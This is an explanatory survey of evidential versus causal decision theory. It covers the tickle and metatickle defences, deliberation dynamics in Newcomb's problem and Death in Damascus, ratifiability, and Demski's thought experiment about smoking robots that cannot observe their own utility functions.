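In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking both boxes once the agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires screens off her act from the prediction. This knowledge, called a metatickle, need not include whether box B is full, as long as it includes everything the predictor used.

The threshold is the same as in the smoking case, because the payoffs are in the same proportion. EDT recommends two boxes only if P(full | one-box) exceeds P(full | two-box) by less than 0.001. Suppose Eve finds by introspection that she is inclined to two-box, and becomes almost sure that box B is empty. But she thinks the predictor may have noticed something about her that she missed, so she puts the chance of a full box at 1.2% if she takes one box and 1.0% if she takes two. One-boxing is then worth $12,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so Eve takes one box even though she is nearly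 99% sure it is empty.

It seems that a predictor could know at least slightly more about an agent than she can learn by introspection. A predictor with a brain scan, or with a long record of the agent's choices, might detect habits that she has never noticed. Players of Newcomb's game tend to have much the same beliefs and desires, since they have all heard the rules and all want the money. One-boxers and two-boxers may differ instead in how they get from those beliefs and desires to a choice, and an agent may not know how she makes that step.

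Huttegger accepts that such a predictor is possible, and that an agent can believe in one without being irrational, but he thinks this agent is in a peculiar position. He says that an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she regards as correct. If her act is still evidence about the prediction after she has taken all her beliefs and desires into account, she must think that something else is influencing her choice, which makes her partly an observer of her own behaviour. Huttegger therefore limits the agreement between EDT and CDT to agents who act with integrity, which he considers the most natural setting for decision theory.

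The limit is reasonable, but it leaves much of Newcomb's problem outside the defence. EDT takes both boxes if we imagine the predictor reading the player's reasons, but it may take only one if we imagine the predictor using a brain scanner.

### Lewis's partly rational agent

The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1981 that the defence works only for fully rational agents. He granted that such an agent cannot face a Newcomb problem, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he argued that decision theory should also say what it is rational for a partly rational agent to do. Something besides her beliefs and desires might influence her choices, or it may be, in Lewis's words, that the agent "cannot quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires" before acting. A little ignorance is enough for the defence to fail. In the smoking example, Eve refrained although her impressions of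 her own urges were right 99% of the time, which is probably better than most people manage.

Huttegger replies that one could say much the same about any normative theory of choice. To apply CDT properly, an agent must identify and weigh the relevant causal relationships, which may also be beyond her. He distinguishes between asking which theory would be the better guide and asking whether a given agent can follow it. To decide which is the better guide, he argues, one should compare the theories when each has all the inputs it calls for. He adds that self-knowledge may be less demanding than it sounds. Following the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, he points out that beliefs about one's own beliefs can be unconscious and inarticulate too, so an agent could have the access she needs without being able to report it.

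The reply succeeds as a defence of comparing idealised theories, but it doesn't answer Lewis's question about what an agent without full self-knowledge should do. EDT recommends that she not smoke. The two theories also require different amounts of self-knowledge in these cases. The description of the smoking lesion includes all the causal information needed to apply CDT, which then recommends smoking whatever the agent believes about herself. EDT recommends smoking only if she knows her own beliefs and desires almost perfectly. Stalnaker's point doesn't remove this difference, because an agent can have some access to her beliefs and desires and still slightly misjudge their strength. Eells himself wrote in 1985, as Sobel quotes him, that a decision theory should ideally apply to "less sophisticated agents."

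Sobel suggests that this wish may have been part of the appeal of ratificationism, Jeffrey's revision of EDT, which tells agents to choose ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as any other on the supposition that the agent has finally decided on it. To apply the rule, the agent has to suppose a decision, which is easier than finding out exactly what she believes and wants. The rule recommends confessing in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma between twins, but in van Fraassen's version it recommends silence, for the same reason that EDT does. Jeffrey had given the rule up by 1983.

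A defender of EDT could also accept the advice it gives to agents with little self-knowledge. Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, holds that EDT and CDT agree in normal circumstances, so intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle which is right. He prefers EDT partly because he thinks CDT is more complex and has an arbitrary bias about time. He doubts whether agents know how their beliefs and desires produce their choices, but this doubt is therefore an objection to Eells's reconciliation and not to EDT. EDT's advice is easier to accept in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxers tend to end up rich, than in the smoking lesion, where Eve would give up a pleasure that does her no harm.

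### When screening off is not enough

EDT and CDT might disagree even when screening off succeeds completely. In the smoking lesion and Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends an act that is better in every state, so once the act stops being evidence about the state, EDT must recommend it too. Sobel constructs a case in which neither act is better in every state, so this argument does not apply.

A filmgoer wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She believes that the cinema flashes a signal on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, if and only if there is popcorn. She also believes that she will almost certainly go for popcorn if and only if the signal influences her. Going would be very good if there is popcorn and very bad if there is none. Sobel says she should stay in her seat, because she is nearly sure there is none. According to EDT, she should go, because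 her going would be almost conclusive evidence that there is popcorn.

Now suppose she follows Eells's recommendation and takes account of her own inclinations while she deliberates. She notices that EDT favours going, so she becomes nearly sure that she will go and hence nearly sure that there is popcorn. Sobel grants for the sake of argument that her act eventually stops being evidence about the popcorn. By then she is confident that it is there, and EDT still favours going.

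A CDT agent with the same final confidence would also go, so Sobel's complaint must be about how the filmgoer became confident. She began with good reason to think that the popcorn had run out, and changed her mind only because she noticed what her decision rule was recommending. Her self-knowledge removed the correlation, but it also gave her a belief that looks like wishful thinking. This is a serious problem for Eells's general claim of agreement, though it does not affect his treatment of the smoking lesion.

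*Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (Sobel 1991) extends the objection to hopes. Sobel argues that agents following EDT and CDT would hope for different things in some cases that involve other people's acts or no acts at all. For example, someone may hope that her brother doesn't smoke, because that would be a sign that he has no lesion. Her knowledge of her own urges doesn't screen off this evidence about him. This matters only if a theory of choice should fit with a theory of what to hope for, as Sobel suggests it should.

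### Whether CDT needs the same help

Eells thought that CDT needed metatickles as well. Armendt discusses a simplified version of his example, by Eells and William Harper, in which an agent has three options and an accurate predictor has forecast only whether she will choose C. The payoffs are:

| | C predicted | C not predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

If *p* is the agent's probability that C was predicted, CDT values A at 1 + 4*p*, B at 3 − *p* and C at 2 + 2*p*. It recommends B if *p* is below 1/3, C if *p* is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A if *p* is above 1/2. But an agent who knew she was choosing A would conclude that the predictor had probably not predicted C, and would prefer B. If she knew she was choosing C, she would conclude that the predictor had predicted it, and would prefer A. Only B still looks best to an agent who knows she is choosing it. Eells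 and Harper conclude that B is the right answer and that CDT alone sometimes gets it wrong. Harper would add a test for ratifiable choices, whereas Eells would have the agent attend to her metatickles.

Armendt disagrees. He thinks that an agent who comes to the problem with a *p* that favours A should choose A. If she notices where her deliberation is heading and revises *p*, she should apply CDT to the revised figure. Armendt separates the question of whether she obtains that information from the question of whether CDT is the right rule for using it. A drawback of his defence is that an agent who chooses A because she thinks the predictor forecast C is relying on a belief that she would give up if she noticed what she was about to do.

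Huttegger has a different worry about agents who follow CDT. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent takes both boxes even if she suspects that hidden factors influence her choices. But an agent who suspects this doesn't believe that her reasons alone determine what she does, so Huttegger thinks she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons."

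## Learning one's inclination while deliberating

The tickle defence requires the agent to know her own beliefs and desires when she chooses, but Eells's basic argument does not explain how she comes to know them. Huttegger thinks the most glaring gap in the defence is its neglect of deliberation. An agent may have only a vague idea of her inclination at first and learn what it is by thinking the problem through. Jeffrey relied on this in 1981, when he argued that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, which may differ from those she started with.

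In Newcomb's problem, noticing an inclination while deliberating can change it. Suppose Eve, who follows EDT, notices that she is leaning towards one-boxing. Her leaning is evidence that she will one-box, and so that the predictor foresaw it and box B is full. It also tells her something about herself that she would otherwise have learned only from her act, so her act becomes weaker evidence about what is in box B. She recalculates the value of each act, her leaning shifts, and the process repeats when she notices the change. Models of this process assume that a deliberating agent has probabilities for her own acts, an assumption Spohn and Levi would reject.

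### Skyrms's model of indecision

Skyrms modelled this loop in 1982. Let *t* be Eve's probability of two-boxing. As Huttegger presents it, the model makes two assumptions:

- *t* rises while two-boxing has the higher value under EDT, falls while one-boxing does, and stays still while they are equal.
- The gap between P(full | one-box) and P(full | two-box) is largest when Eve is undecided, and shrinks continuously to zero as *t* approaches 0 or 1.

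The rule for *t* is reasonable if Eve treats the current values as her best estimates of the final ones. The shrinking gap represents the metatickle. By the time Eve is nearly certain what she will do, she has learned nearly everything her act could reveal about her. If the gap stayed at 0.98, one-boxing would always have the higher value and *t* would fall to zero.

With the usual payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing only while the gap is above 0.001. A gap that is wide in the middle and zero at both ends must cross that threshold on each side. For example, suppose the gap is 3.92 × *t* × (1 − *t*), which comes to 0.98 when *t* is a half. It equals 0.001 when *t* is about 0.000255 and again when *t* is about 0.999745. This gives three regions:

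- Below 0.000255, two-boxing has the higher value, so *t* rises.
- Between 0.000255 and 0.999745, one-boxing has the higher value, so *t* falls.
- Above 0.999745, two-boxing has the higher value, so *t* rises to 1.

Deliberation therefore has two stable end points. If Eve starts out almost certain that she will two-box, she becomes completely certain. From nearly any other starting point, she moves to *t* = 0.000255 and stays there, because any small change in either direction reverses itself. She is then almost certain that she will take one box, but if she became any more certain, she would begin to prefer taking two. Skyrms described such an agent as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts."

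Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, suggests treating a state like this as the best estimate of what the agent would do if she had to choose at once. On that reading, Eve would take both boxes about once in 3,900 times. EDT and CDT still disagree, even though Eve has been learning about herself while deliberating. EDT permits either act because their values are equal, whereas CDT forbids one-boxing.

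### Eells's appeal to urgency

In a 1984 reply, Eells kept the shrinking gap but dropped the rule that *t* always moves towards the act with the higher value. His agent also has an attitude to how urgently she needs to act. If she wants a decision soon, she avoids indecision late in deliberation, and Eells argued that she ends up taking both boxes.

Huttegger objects that Eells has described a new deliberative decision theory that includes only parts of EDT, because an agent's tendency to hurry or procrastinate is not part of her preferences as EDT represents them. Even if the new theory agrees with CDT, it doesn't follow that EDT does. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would lead to two-boxing. The example above supports him, because Eve's point of indecision is very close to certain one-boxing and very far from certain two-boxing. If she simply wanted to make up her mind, one-boxing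 would be the obvious choice.

### Huttegger's model

Huttegger keeps the rule for *t* and changes the assumption about the gap. In Skyrms's model, the gap depends only on *t*, so it stops shrinking when *t* stops changing. But two acts can have equal values while one is still better evidence of a full box. Eve then has more to learn about herself, and it is hard to see why she should stop thinking. In Huttegger's model, P(full | one-box) and P(full | two-box) move towards each other as long as they differ, whether or not *t* is changing, and remain equal once they are equal.

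In the two-variable version, *y* is the probability that box B is full given two-boxing, and 1 − *y* is the probability that it is full given one-boxing. The EDT values are:

- One box: (1 − *y*) × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: *y* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

They are equal when 1 − 2*y* = 0.001, which gives *y* = 0.4995. Huttegger specifies the direction in which *y* moves but not its speed. Suppose that Eve starts with *t* = 0.5 and *y* = 0.01, and that each round of reflection halves the gap:

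| Rounds of reflection | *y* | One box | Two boxes | Eve's leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | $990,000 | $11,000 | towards one box |
| 1 | 0.2550 | $745,000 | $256,000 | towards one box |
| 5 | 0.4847 | $515,313 | $485,688 | towards one box |
| 9 | 0.4990 | $500,957 | $500,043 | towards one box |
| 10 | 0.4995 | $500,479 | $500,522 | towards two boxes |
| No limit | 0.5000 | $500,000 | $501,000 | towards two boxes |

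For nine rounds Eve becomes more confident that she will one-box. By the tenth, *y* has just passed the point where the values are equal, and her leaning reverses. From then on *t* rises, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. If she stopped reflecting exactly when the values were equal, the slightest further narrowing of the gap would start her moving towards two boxes.

Eve ends up thinking the box is equally likely to be full or empty only because the two-variable version makes the two conditional probabilities add up to 1. Huttegger also gives a version in which they vary separately. Deliberation in that version still ends in two-boxing, but Eve's final probability that the box is full depends on further assumptions, and under one natural choice she becomes certain that it is empty.

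The model assumes that reflection closes the gap, and once the gap is closed, EDT must recommend taking both boxes. Huttegger adds an argument that lasting indecision need not stop Eve from reaching that point. She still needs enough time, since she would take one box if she had to choose after nine rounds. How fast she reflects is not part of her preferences either, so his complaint about Eells partly applies to his own model. He could answer that Eve closes the gap by learning, which changes what she believes, whereas urgency concerns what she wants.

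The gap closes completely only if Eve acts with integrity, that is, only on her beliefs, her desires and the rule she accepts. If she thinks that hidden factors also influence her, some of the gap will remain however long she reflects. She may still take both boxes if the remaining gap is small enough. Two-boxing ends up worth $500 more if the gap levels off at 0.0005, but if it levels off at 0.002, one-boxing stays $1,000 ahead and her leaning never reverses.

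With a perfect predictor, EDT and CDT can value acts differently throughout deliberation, even without hidden factors. *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) describes a "nice demon" who always correctly predicts which of two acts an agent will perform and rewards her for doing as predicted, with 1 unit for Act 1 and 2 units for Act 2. The agent starts with zero credence in a mistaken prediction. If she later gave a mistake some probability, a bettor could buy a bet on it from her for nothing and sell it back at a profit, so a coherent agent never gives it any. EDT therefore values the acts at 1 and 2 throughout. CDT values them at 1 and 0 once she is certain of Act 1, and at 0 and 2 once she is certain of Act 2, so its values never match EDT's.

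Skyrms concludes that no coherent, continuous process of deliberation makes EDT and CDT agree from every starting point. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. If Eve begins certain that the predictor is right about her, the gap stays at 1, and EDT recommends taking one box however long she thinks. Skyrms allows that a defender of Eells might rule out such extreme starting beliefs for a rational agent.

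### Ratifiable acts

Jeffrey meant his ratificationism to lead to two-boxing more directly, since Eve doesn't have to wait for her beliefs to settle before supposing that she has decided. Sobel quotes Jeffrey's slogan, "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

Skyrms gives a precise definition. Let U(B | A) be the value that CDT would assign to act B if the agent had just learned that she was performing act A:

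U(B | A) = Σₛ P(s | A) × u(B, s)

Act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(X | A) for every alternative X. In Newcomb's problem, if Eve learns that she is one-boxing, box B is 99% likely to be full, so taking only box B is worth $990,000 and taking both boxes is worth $991,000, which means one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she learns that she is two-boxing, taking only box B is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

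Jeffrey hoped to get the results of CDT without using causal notions. On Skyrms's definition this is impossible, because the definition requires identifying which states the acts do not influence. Someone who can identify those states might as well apply CDT directly.

The definition helps show what follows from an agent knowing her own rule. Suppose an agent knows from the start that she will choose by CDT after considering whatever information she gets, and knows how she would break any tie. Skyrms proves that she must then be certain of choosing a ratifiable act. Only two-boxing is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, so her probability of one-boxing is already zero before she deliberates. EDT therefore can't give one-boxing a value, and the usual conflict between the theories can't be stated for her.

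### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper give the best-known case in which CDT's advice depends on what the agent expects to do. A man in Damascus meets Death, who tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He will die if and only if he is in the city named in Death's appointment book, which was drawn up weeks earlier from very reliable predictions.

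Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, calls the traveller Tereza, values her survival at 10 and makes fleeing cost 1:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If *p* is Tereza's probability that Death will be in Aleppo, CDT values staying at 10*p* and fleeing at 9 − 10*p*, so it recommends fleeing when *p* is below 0.45. Suppose the predictions are 99% accurate. If Tereza thinks she is 20% likely to flee, then *p* is 0.206, and fleeing is worth 6.94 against 2.06 for staying, which gives her a reason to expect to flee. But if she becomes 80% sure of fleeing, *p* rises to 0.794, and staying is worth 7.94 against 1.06 for fleeing. Neither act is ratifiable, because once she is confident that she will do one, CDT recommends the other.

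EDT avoids this difficulty because it assigns 0.1 to staying and −0.9 to fleeing, whatever Tereza expects to do. She will probably die either way, so she may as well spare herself the journey.

Whether a follower of CDT ever reaches a stable expectation about what she will do depends on how quickly she revises it. An online calculator, *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo, 2008), uses a rule called Nash dynamics. The rule averages the values of the acts, weighted by their current probabilities, and raises the probability of any act worth more than that average. A constant, *k*, controls the speed, and higher values make the agent more cautious. If Tereza starts with a 20% probability of fleeing and *k* is 10, the probability rises to 42%, then 44%, and approaches about 44.9%. If *k* is 1, it jumps to 84%, falls to 11% and rises again to 87%.

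At 44.9%, *p* is 0.45 and both acts are worth 4.5, so Tereza has no reason to change her mind again. (Khan gives 47.4% for this point, which does not follow from these payoffs and 99% accuracy.) Philosophers disagree about whether she has to reach it before she acts. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, compares three answers:

- Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational agent must be in equilibrium when she chooses, and that she should then perform a mixture of the acts, with probabilities to match.
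- James Joyce holds that she must first use all the relevant information she can get for free, including what she learns from her own deliberation. This takes her to equilibrium, where she may pick either act.
- Armendt holds that CDT applies at every moment to the beliefs she has then, so an agent who stops early should do whatever looks best when she stops.

Armendt uses his answer to defend CDT against a counterexample by Andy Egan. Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10 and not shooting is worth 0. She expects not to shoot, but thinks she would hit him if she did. She also knows of a brain lesion that causes both attempted murder and bad aim. CDT recommends shooting, and Egan finds this irrational, since a person who shoots probably has the lesion and will miss. Armendt replies that this intuition comes from stopping after one step of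 deliberation, which Egan gives no reason to do. Once Mary expects to shoot, CDT recommends not shooting. If she then expects to refrain, she will think she probably lacks the lesion, and CDT will favour shooting again.

This seems right as a reply to Egan, but it makes the advice depend heavily on when an agent stops deliberating. Armendt accepts that, and he points out that deliberation usually takes time and effort. He suggests that anyone who foresees how deliberation will go in such a problem should "just pick."

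Since neither act is ratifiable, Tereza cannot know in advance both that she will choose by CDT and how she would break a tie. Skyrms makes this point with a "mean demon" who never errs. The agent loses 50 if the demon catches her doing Act 1 and 100 if he catches her doing Act 2. If she gets no new information and does not know how she would break a tie, she can still know that she will follow CDT, but only if her probabilities are exactly 2/3 for Act 1 and 1/3 for Act 2.

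### Where the two probabilities meet

Khan applies Huttegger's model to a Tereza who follows EDT. Let *v* be her probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays, and *w* the same probability given that she flees. EDT values staying at 10*v* and fleeing at 9 − 10*w*, so the acts are equally good when *v* + *w* = 0.9. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding condition is that the two conditional probabilities differ by 0.001. Reflection that makes the difference vanish is certain to cross that line, but it need not change the sum of the two probabilities at all. Tereza's decision can therefore depend on how the gap closes. With a 99% accurate prediction, *v* starts at 0.01 and *w* at 0.99, and it could close in several ways:

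| How the gap closes | Final chance of Death in Aleppo | Stay | Flee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both move to their average | 0.50 | 5 | 4 |
| *v* rises to meet *w* | 0.99 | 9.9 | −0.9 |
| *w* falls to meet *v* | 0.01 | 0.1 | 8.9 |

Khan considers averaging the most plausible, because both starting figures reflect the same belief about Death's reliability and Tereza has no reason to favour either. Averaging keeps *v* + *w* constant, so where she ends up depends on whether that sum is above or below 0.9. If it is above, she becomes certain to stay, and if it is below, she becomes certain to flee. If it is exactly 0.9, her probability of fleeing never changes.

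Khan proves that this holds for every problem with the same form. If fleeing costs *c* and survival is better than death by *d*, where *c* is no greater than *d*, the acts are equally good when *v* + *w* = (*d* − *c*)/*d*. In problems like Newcomb's, with a sure gain of *c* and a prize of *d*, they are equally good when the conditional probabilities differ by *c*/*d*. So EDT reaches CDT's answer in Newcomb's problem by any route that closes the gap between those probabilities. To reach the equilibrium that Joyce recommends in Death in Damascus, Tereza would have to avoid the averaging route and arrive at exactly the right probability of fleeing just as *v* and *w* met at 0.45, unless she started at that probability with *v* + *w* already equal to 0.9. In that case, deliberation would have played no part in getting her there.

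Averaging also has the odd result that Tereza finishes certain she will stay, yet thinks Death equally likely to be in either city, even though she began by thinking his book 99% reliable about her. If her certainty of staying made her 99% sure that Death would be in Damascus, fleeing would look far better and her decision would be unsettled again.

The meeting point also matters for Sobel's objection that deliberation can remove a correlation and still settle on the wrong act. His filmgoer is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out, but takes her going for it as a sign that some is left. Suppose that going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, and that staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. She is 99% sure that she will stay, and the chance of popcorn is 99% given that she goes and 1% given that she stays, or about 2% overall. Under CDT, going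 has an expected value of about −9.6 and staying has one of about zero. Under EDT, going has an expected value of 9.8.

If reflection makes the two conditional probabilities equal, EDT will favour going whenever their shared value is above about 0.45. In Sobel's account, both end up near 1. Averaging them would give 0.5, and the agent would still go. She would stay if both ended up near her original 2%.

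A defender of Eells could argue that they should meet there. The filmgoer leans towards going because of an EDT calculation that would have come out the same with no signal on the screen, so if she understood her own reasoning, she would not treat the leaning as evidence about popcorn. But Sobel's further argument makes this hard to defend. If she firmly decided to stay and then learned that she was going after all, the natural explanation would be that the signal had overridden her decision. Going would again be strong evidence of popcorn, so EDT would again favour going. By Jeffrey's test, going is ratifiable and staying is not. Skyrms's definition uses CDT's values, and with these numbers it makes both acts ratifiable, so it allows her to stay but gives her no reason to prefer staying.

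## Agents that do not know their own goals or beliefs

In the cases so far, an agent could notice its urges or discover its inclination by deliberating. But desires that an agent has no way of discovering might still determine what it does. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (Demski 2017) describes robots in this position. Demski wanted a replacement for the smoking lesion, which he considers ill-posed for agents that follow EDT.

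### The smoking robots

Each robot has two modules. One stores its beliefs, which consist of a set of probabilities and, if the robot follows CDT, a causal graph. The other uses those beliefs and the robot's utility function to calculate the value of each act. The beliefs do not include the utility function, and the robot cannot observe its calculations, so it can learn what it wants only from its acts. The tickle defence is therefore not available.

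There are equal numbers of two types. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, while non-smoke-lovers value it at −1 because of the expense. All robots value their own destruction at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and no other robots. The robots know all this, but they have not seen the list. The payoffs are:

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
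|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |

A robot applies its own utility function in both columns. A smoke-lover therefore counts 10 for smoking and surviving, although only non-smoke-lovers survive.

Suppose the robots follow EDT and occasionally explore by smoking at random. Non-smoke-lovers smoke only when they explore. If smoke-lovers smoke *k* times as often, the probability of destruction is *k*/(*k* + 1) given smoking. It stays at about 0.5 given abstaining, as long as smoking is rare. A smoke-lover then calculates as follows:

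| How often smoke-lovers smoke | Chance of destruction if it smokes | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the exploration rate | 0.5 | −40 | −50 |
| 1.5 times that rate | 0.6 | −50 | −50 |
| 4 times that rate | 0.8 | −70 | −50 |
| Nearly always | about 1 | about −90 | about 0 |

If smoke-lovers smoked only when exploring, smoking would be no evidence that the hunter was coming, and they would all want to smoke. If they nearly always smoked, it would be almost conclusive evidence, and they would all want to stop. The only stable smoking rate is 1.5 times the exploration rate, where smoking and abstaining are both worth −50 to a smoke-lover. Demski suggests that a little noise in the calculations could keep the robots there. A non-smoke-lover values smoking at −61 at that rate, so it abstains.

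Smoke-lovers that follow EDT therefore hardly ever smoke, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Under CDT, the chance of being on the list is the same for both acts, so smoking is always worth 10 more to a smoke-lover. A smoke-lover that follows CDT therefore smokes and ends up with −90, while most of its EDT counterparts end up with −100. This comparison favours CDT, though it is the same kind that one-boxers often make when they point out that they leave Newcomb's problem richer than two-boxers.

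The result changes if nearly all the robots are smoke-lovers. A commenter on Demski's post worked out that once smoke-lovers make up more than 90% of the population, they smoke much more often than the exploration rate. At 95%, they smoke about 53% of the time. Abstaining is then only weak evidence that a robot isn't a smoke-lover, since most robots that abstain are smoke-lovers too. Smoking is also never worth less than −90 to a smoke-lover.

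Demski tentatively explains why CDT does better than EDT. An ideal agent could condition on everything that goes into its decision, and EDT and CDT would then agree. A robot that cannot condition on its utility function treats its action as evidence about that function. CDT removes this connection, as conditioning on the utility function would have done.

### Why updateless choice does not help

Updateless choice helps when an observation has led the agent astray, because the agent can choose using its earlier beliefs instead. A smoke-lover has made no such observation. Its beliefs already leave open which type it is, and choosing the policy of smoking is as much a sign of being a smoke-lover as smoking is. Demski concludes that reasoning from a state of greater ignorance would not help the robot.

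A commenter suggested a way round this. The robots could choose a program that looks up their true utilities and then follows CDT. If both types chose it, choosing it would reveal nothing, and smoke-lovers would go on to smoke. But the two types would value the program differently, because each evaluates it with its own utility function while thinking it equally likely to be either type:

- For a smoke-lover, the program is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 0 = −45, compared with −50 for always abstaining.
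- For a non-smoke-lover, it is worth 0.5 × (−101) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.5, compared with −50.

The non-smoke-lover fears that it might turn out to be a smoke-lover and waste money on smoking, so it prefers to abstain. Choosing the program then becomes a sign of being a smoke-lover, and the original problem returns. The commenter accepted this objection when another participant raised it.

### Reversing the payoffs

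In the comments on Demski's post, Johannes Treutlein describes a version in which CDT does worse. The hunter is the same, but the robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 units of pleasure, followed by an illness worth −100 unless the hunter destroys the robot first. Smoking is therefore worth 10 to a smoke-lover that is destroyed and −90 to one that isn't. Abstaining is worth 0 and non-smoke-lovers value smoking at −100, whether or not they are destroyed.

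A smoke-lover that follows CDT thinks it has a 50% chance of being on the list. It values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains. But every smoke-lover is on the list, so it would have gained 10 by smoking. A smoke-lover that follows EDT reasons that non-smoke-lovers never have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover and the hunter will destroy it. That makes smoking worth about 10, so it smokes.

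EDT gets this answer only if the robot already expects smoke-lovers to smoke. EDT's value for smoking is 100 times the probability of destruction given smoking, minus 90, so that probability must be above 0.9. With exploration, smoke-lovers must therefore smoke more than nine times as often as non-smoke-lovers. If the robots expect smoke-lovers to smoke only when exploring, EDT also gives −40. The robots then abstain, which makes their expectation true, much as Eve's came true when she was certain of two-boxing.

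The example is a problem for Demski's explanation. A smoke-lover that knew its own utility function would smoke in both versions, but CDT recommends smoking only in the first. Ignoring the evidence from an act is therefore not a reliable substitute for the self-knowledge that would have screened off that evidence.

Treutlein thinks the real fault is that the robots calculate inconsistently, using their actual type to value outcomes but not to assign probabilities. A smoke-lover gives some probability to being a non-smoke-lover, but still values the outcome in that case as a smoke-lover would. In a consistent calculation, the robot would value each possibility with the utility function it would have in that possibility. Both types would then get the same numbers and make the same choice, so a robot's choice would not be evidence of its type.

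This removes the false evidence, but it also stops the robots from acting on their own tastes. With Demski's payoffs, every robot would value smoking at 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining at −50, so they would all smoke, including those that dislike it.

### The magic sword

Another commenter defends CDT's answer to Treutlein's version by retelling it. A kingdom has good and evil people, who don't necessarily know which they are. A magic sword guides a good person to heroic deeds, which she values at 10, but afflicts an evil person with extreme itching for life. A good person who thinks she is equally likely to be good or evil values taking the sword at −40, the same value the smoke-lover gave smoking. Leaving the sword alone seems sensible for her.

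She might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding the sword and conclude that she must be good. The commenter agrees that she should then take the sword, but considers the glow extra information that the description does not give her. Without that information, she should decline the sword, as CDT recommends.

The retelling makes CDT's caution look reasonable. But CDT got the right answer to Demski's version only because a smoke-lover's values include the 10 units for smoking, even though the smoke-lover does not know that it likes smoking. A defender of CDT has to explain why an unknown desire may affect the values in the calculation but not the probabilities. They could answer that desires are meant to determine what an agent aims at, whereas probabilities should reflect only its evidence. That is a traditional view of decision theory, but it leaves the smoke-lover in Treutlein's version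 worse off only because the agent cannot base its probabilities on a desire that already affects its values.

### Demski's gain rule

Demski called Treutlein's case an excellent example and looked for a rule that would handle both versions. His suggestion was to choose the act with the greatest "gain". To find the gain of an act, the agent first supposes that it performs the act and updates its beliefs about itself. Keeping those beliefs fixed, it then compares the act with the alternative:

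Gain(a) = E(U | a) − E(U | a, do(other act))

In Demski's version, smoking has a gain of 10 and abstaining has a gain of −10, whatever the robot believes about itself, so smoke-lovers smoke. In Treutlein's version, smoking has a gain of about 10 if it is nearly conclusive evidence of being a smoke-lover. Abstaining has a gain of 90 − 100*r*, where *r* is the probability of being a smoke-lover given abstaining. Treutlein corrected Demski, who had thought this gain was 0. It is above 10 whenever *r* is below 0.8. In a population split equally, *r* is at most about 0.5, so abstaining has a gain of at least about 40 and the rule recommends it.

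Demski withdrew the claim that his rule solved both cases. He noted that it resembles Jeffrey's ratifiability, which handles the two cases slightly better. On Skyrms's definition, smoking is the only ratifiable act for a smoke-lover in Demski's version. In Treutlein's version, smoking is ratifiable if it is strong evidence of being a smoke-lover, but abstaining is ratifiable too, so ratifiability allows the right answer, smoking, but doesn't require it.

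### How common this ignorance is

Demski admits that his robots are badly designed, but in 2017 he thought the design was a realistic extrapolation of existing AI systems and a fair model of one way people don't know their own values. His main doubt was whether the lesson extends to other kinds of self-ignorance.

An exchange in the comments suggests that ordinary uncertainty is not enough. A commenter imagined an agent considering a mission with an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 1,000. The agent can first run a computation that reduces its payoff by 10 and changes the chance of success to either 1% or 99%. Under CDT, running the computation first has an expected value of 34.5, and attempting the mission without it has an expected value of −450. The commenter argued that an EDT agent could not settle on always running the computation, because it would then attempt the mission only after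 a favourable result, and attempting it straight away would be evidence of a 99% chance of success. The commenter expected such an agent to run the computation usually but sometimes attempt the mission without it.

The reply was that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including the fact that it has not run the computation. If the agent sometimes skips the computation while exploring, it finds that skipping does badly on average, so EDT recommends running the computation. The commenter conceded the mistake but suggested that the example still showed roughly how badly designed an agent must be before EDT and CDT recommend different actions.

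People may be worse at knowing their desires than this suggests. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, a discussion of Ahmed's chapter on the tickle defence, Schwarz sees no good reason why a rational agent must know her own desires fully. If he is right, a theory of rational choice can't simply exclude agents like the robots as irrational.

### Self-confident decision theories

In Treutlein's consistent calculation, both the values and the probabilities reflect the agent's ignorance of its utility function. The probabilities can instead take account of the utility function, and Isaacs and Levinstein defend a general rule of this kind in *Decision Theory without Luminosity* (*Mind*, 2023). Timothy Williamson calls a condition luminous if, whenever it holds, an agent can know that it holds. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that an agent's decision situation, meaning its actual credences, utilities and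 available acts, is not luminous. For instance, nobody can reliably tell a credence of 0.523924357 from one of 0.523924358.

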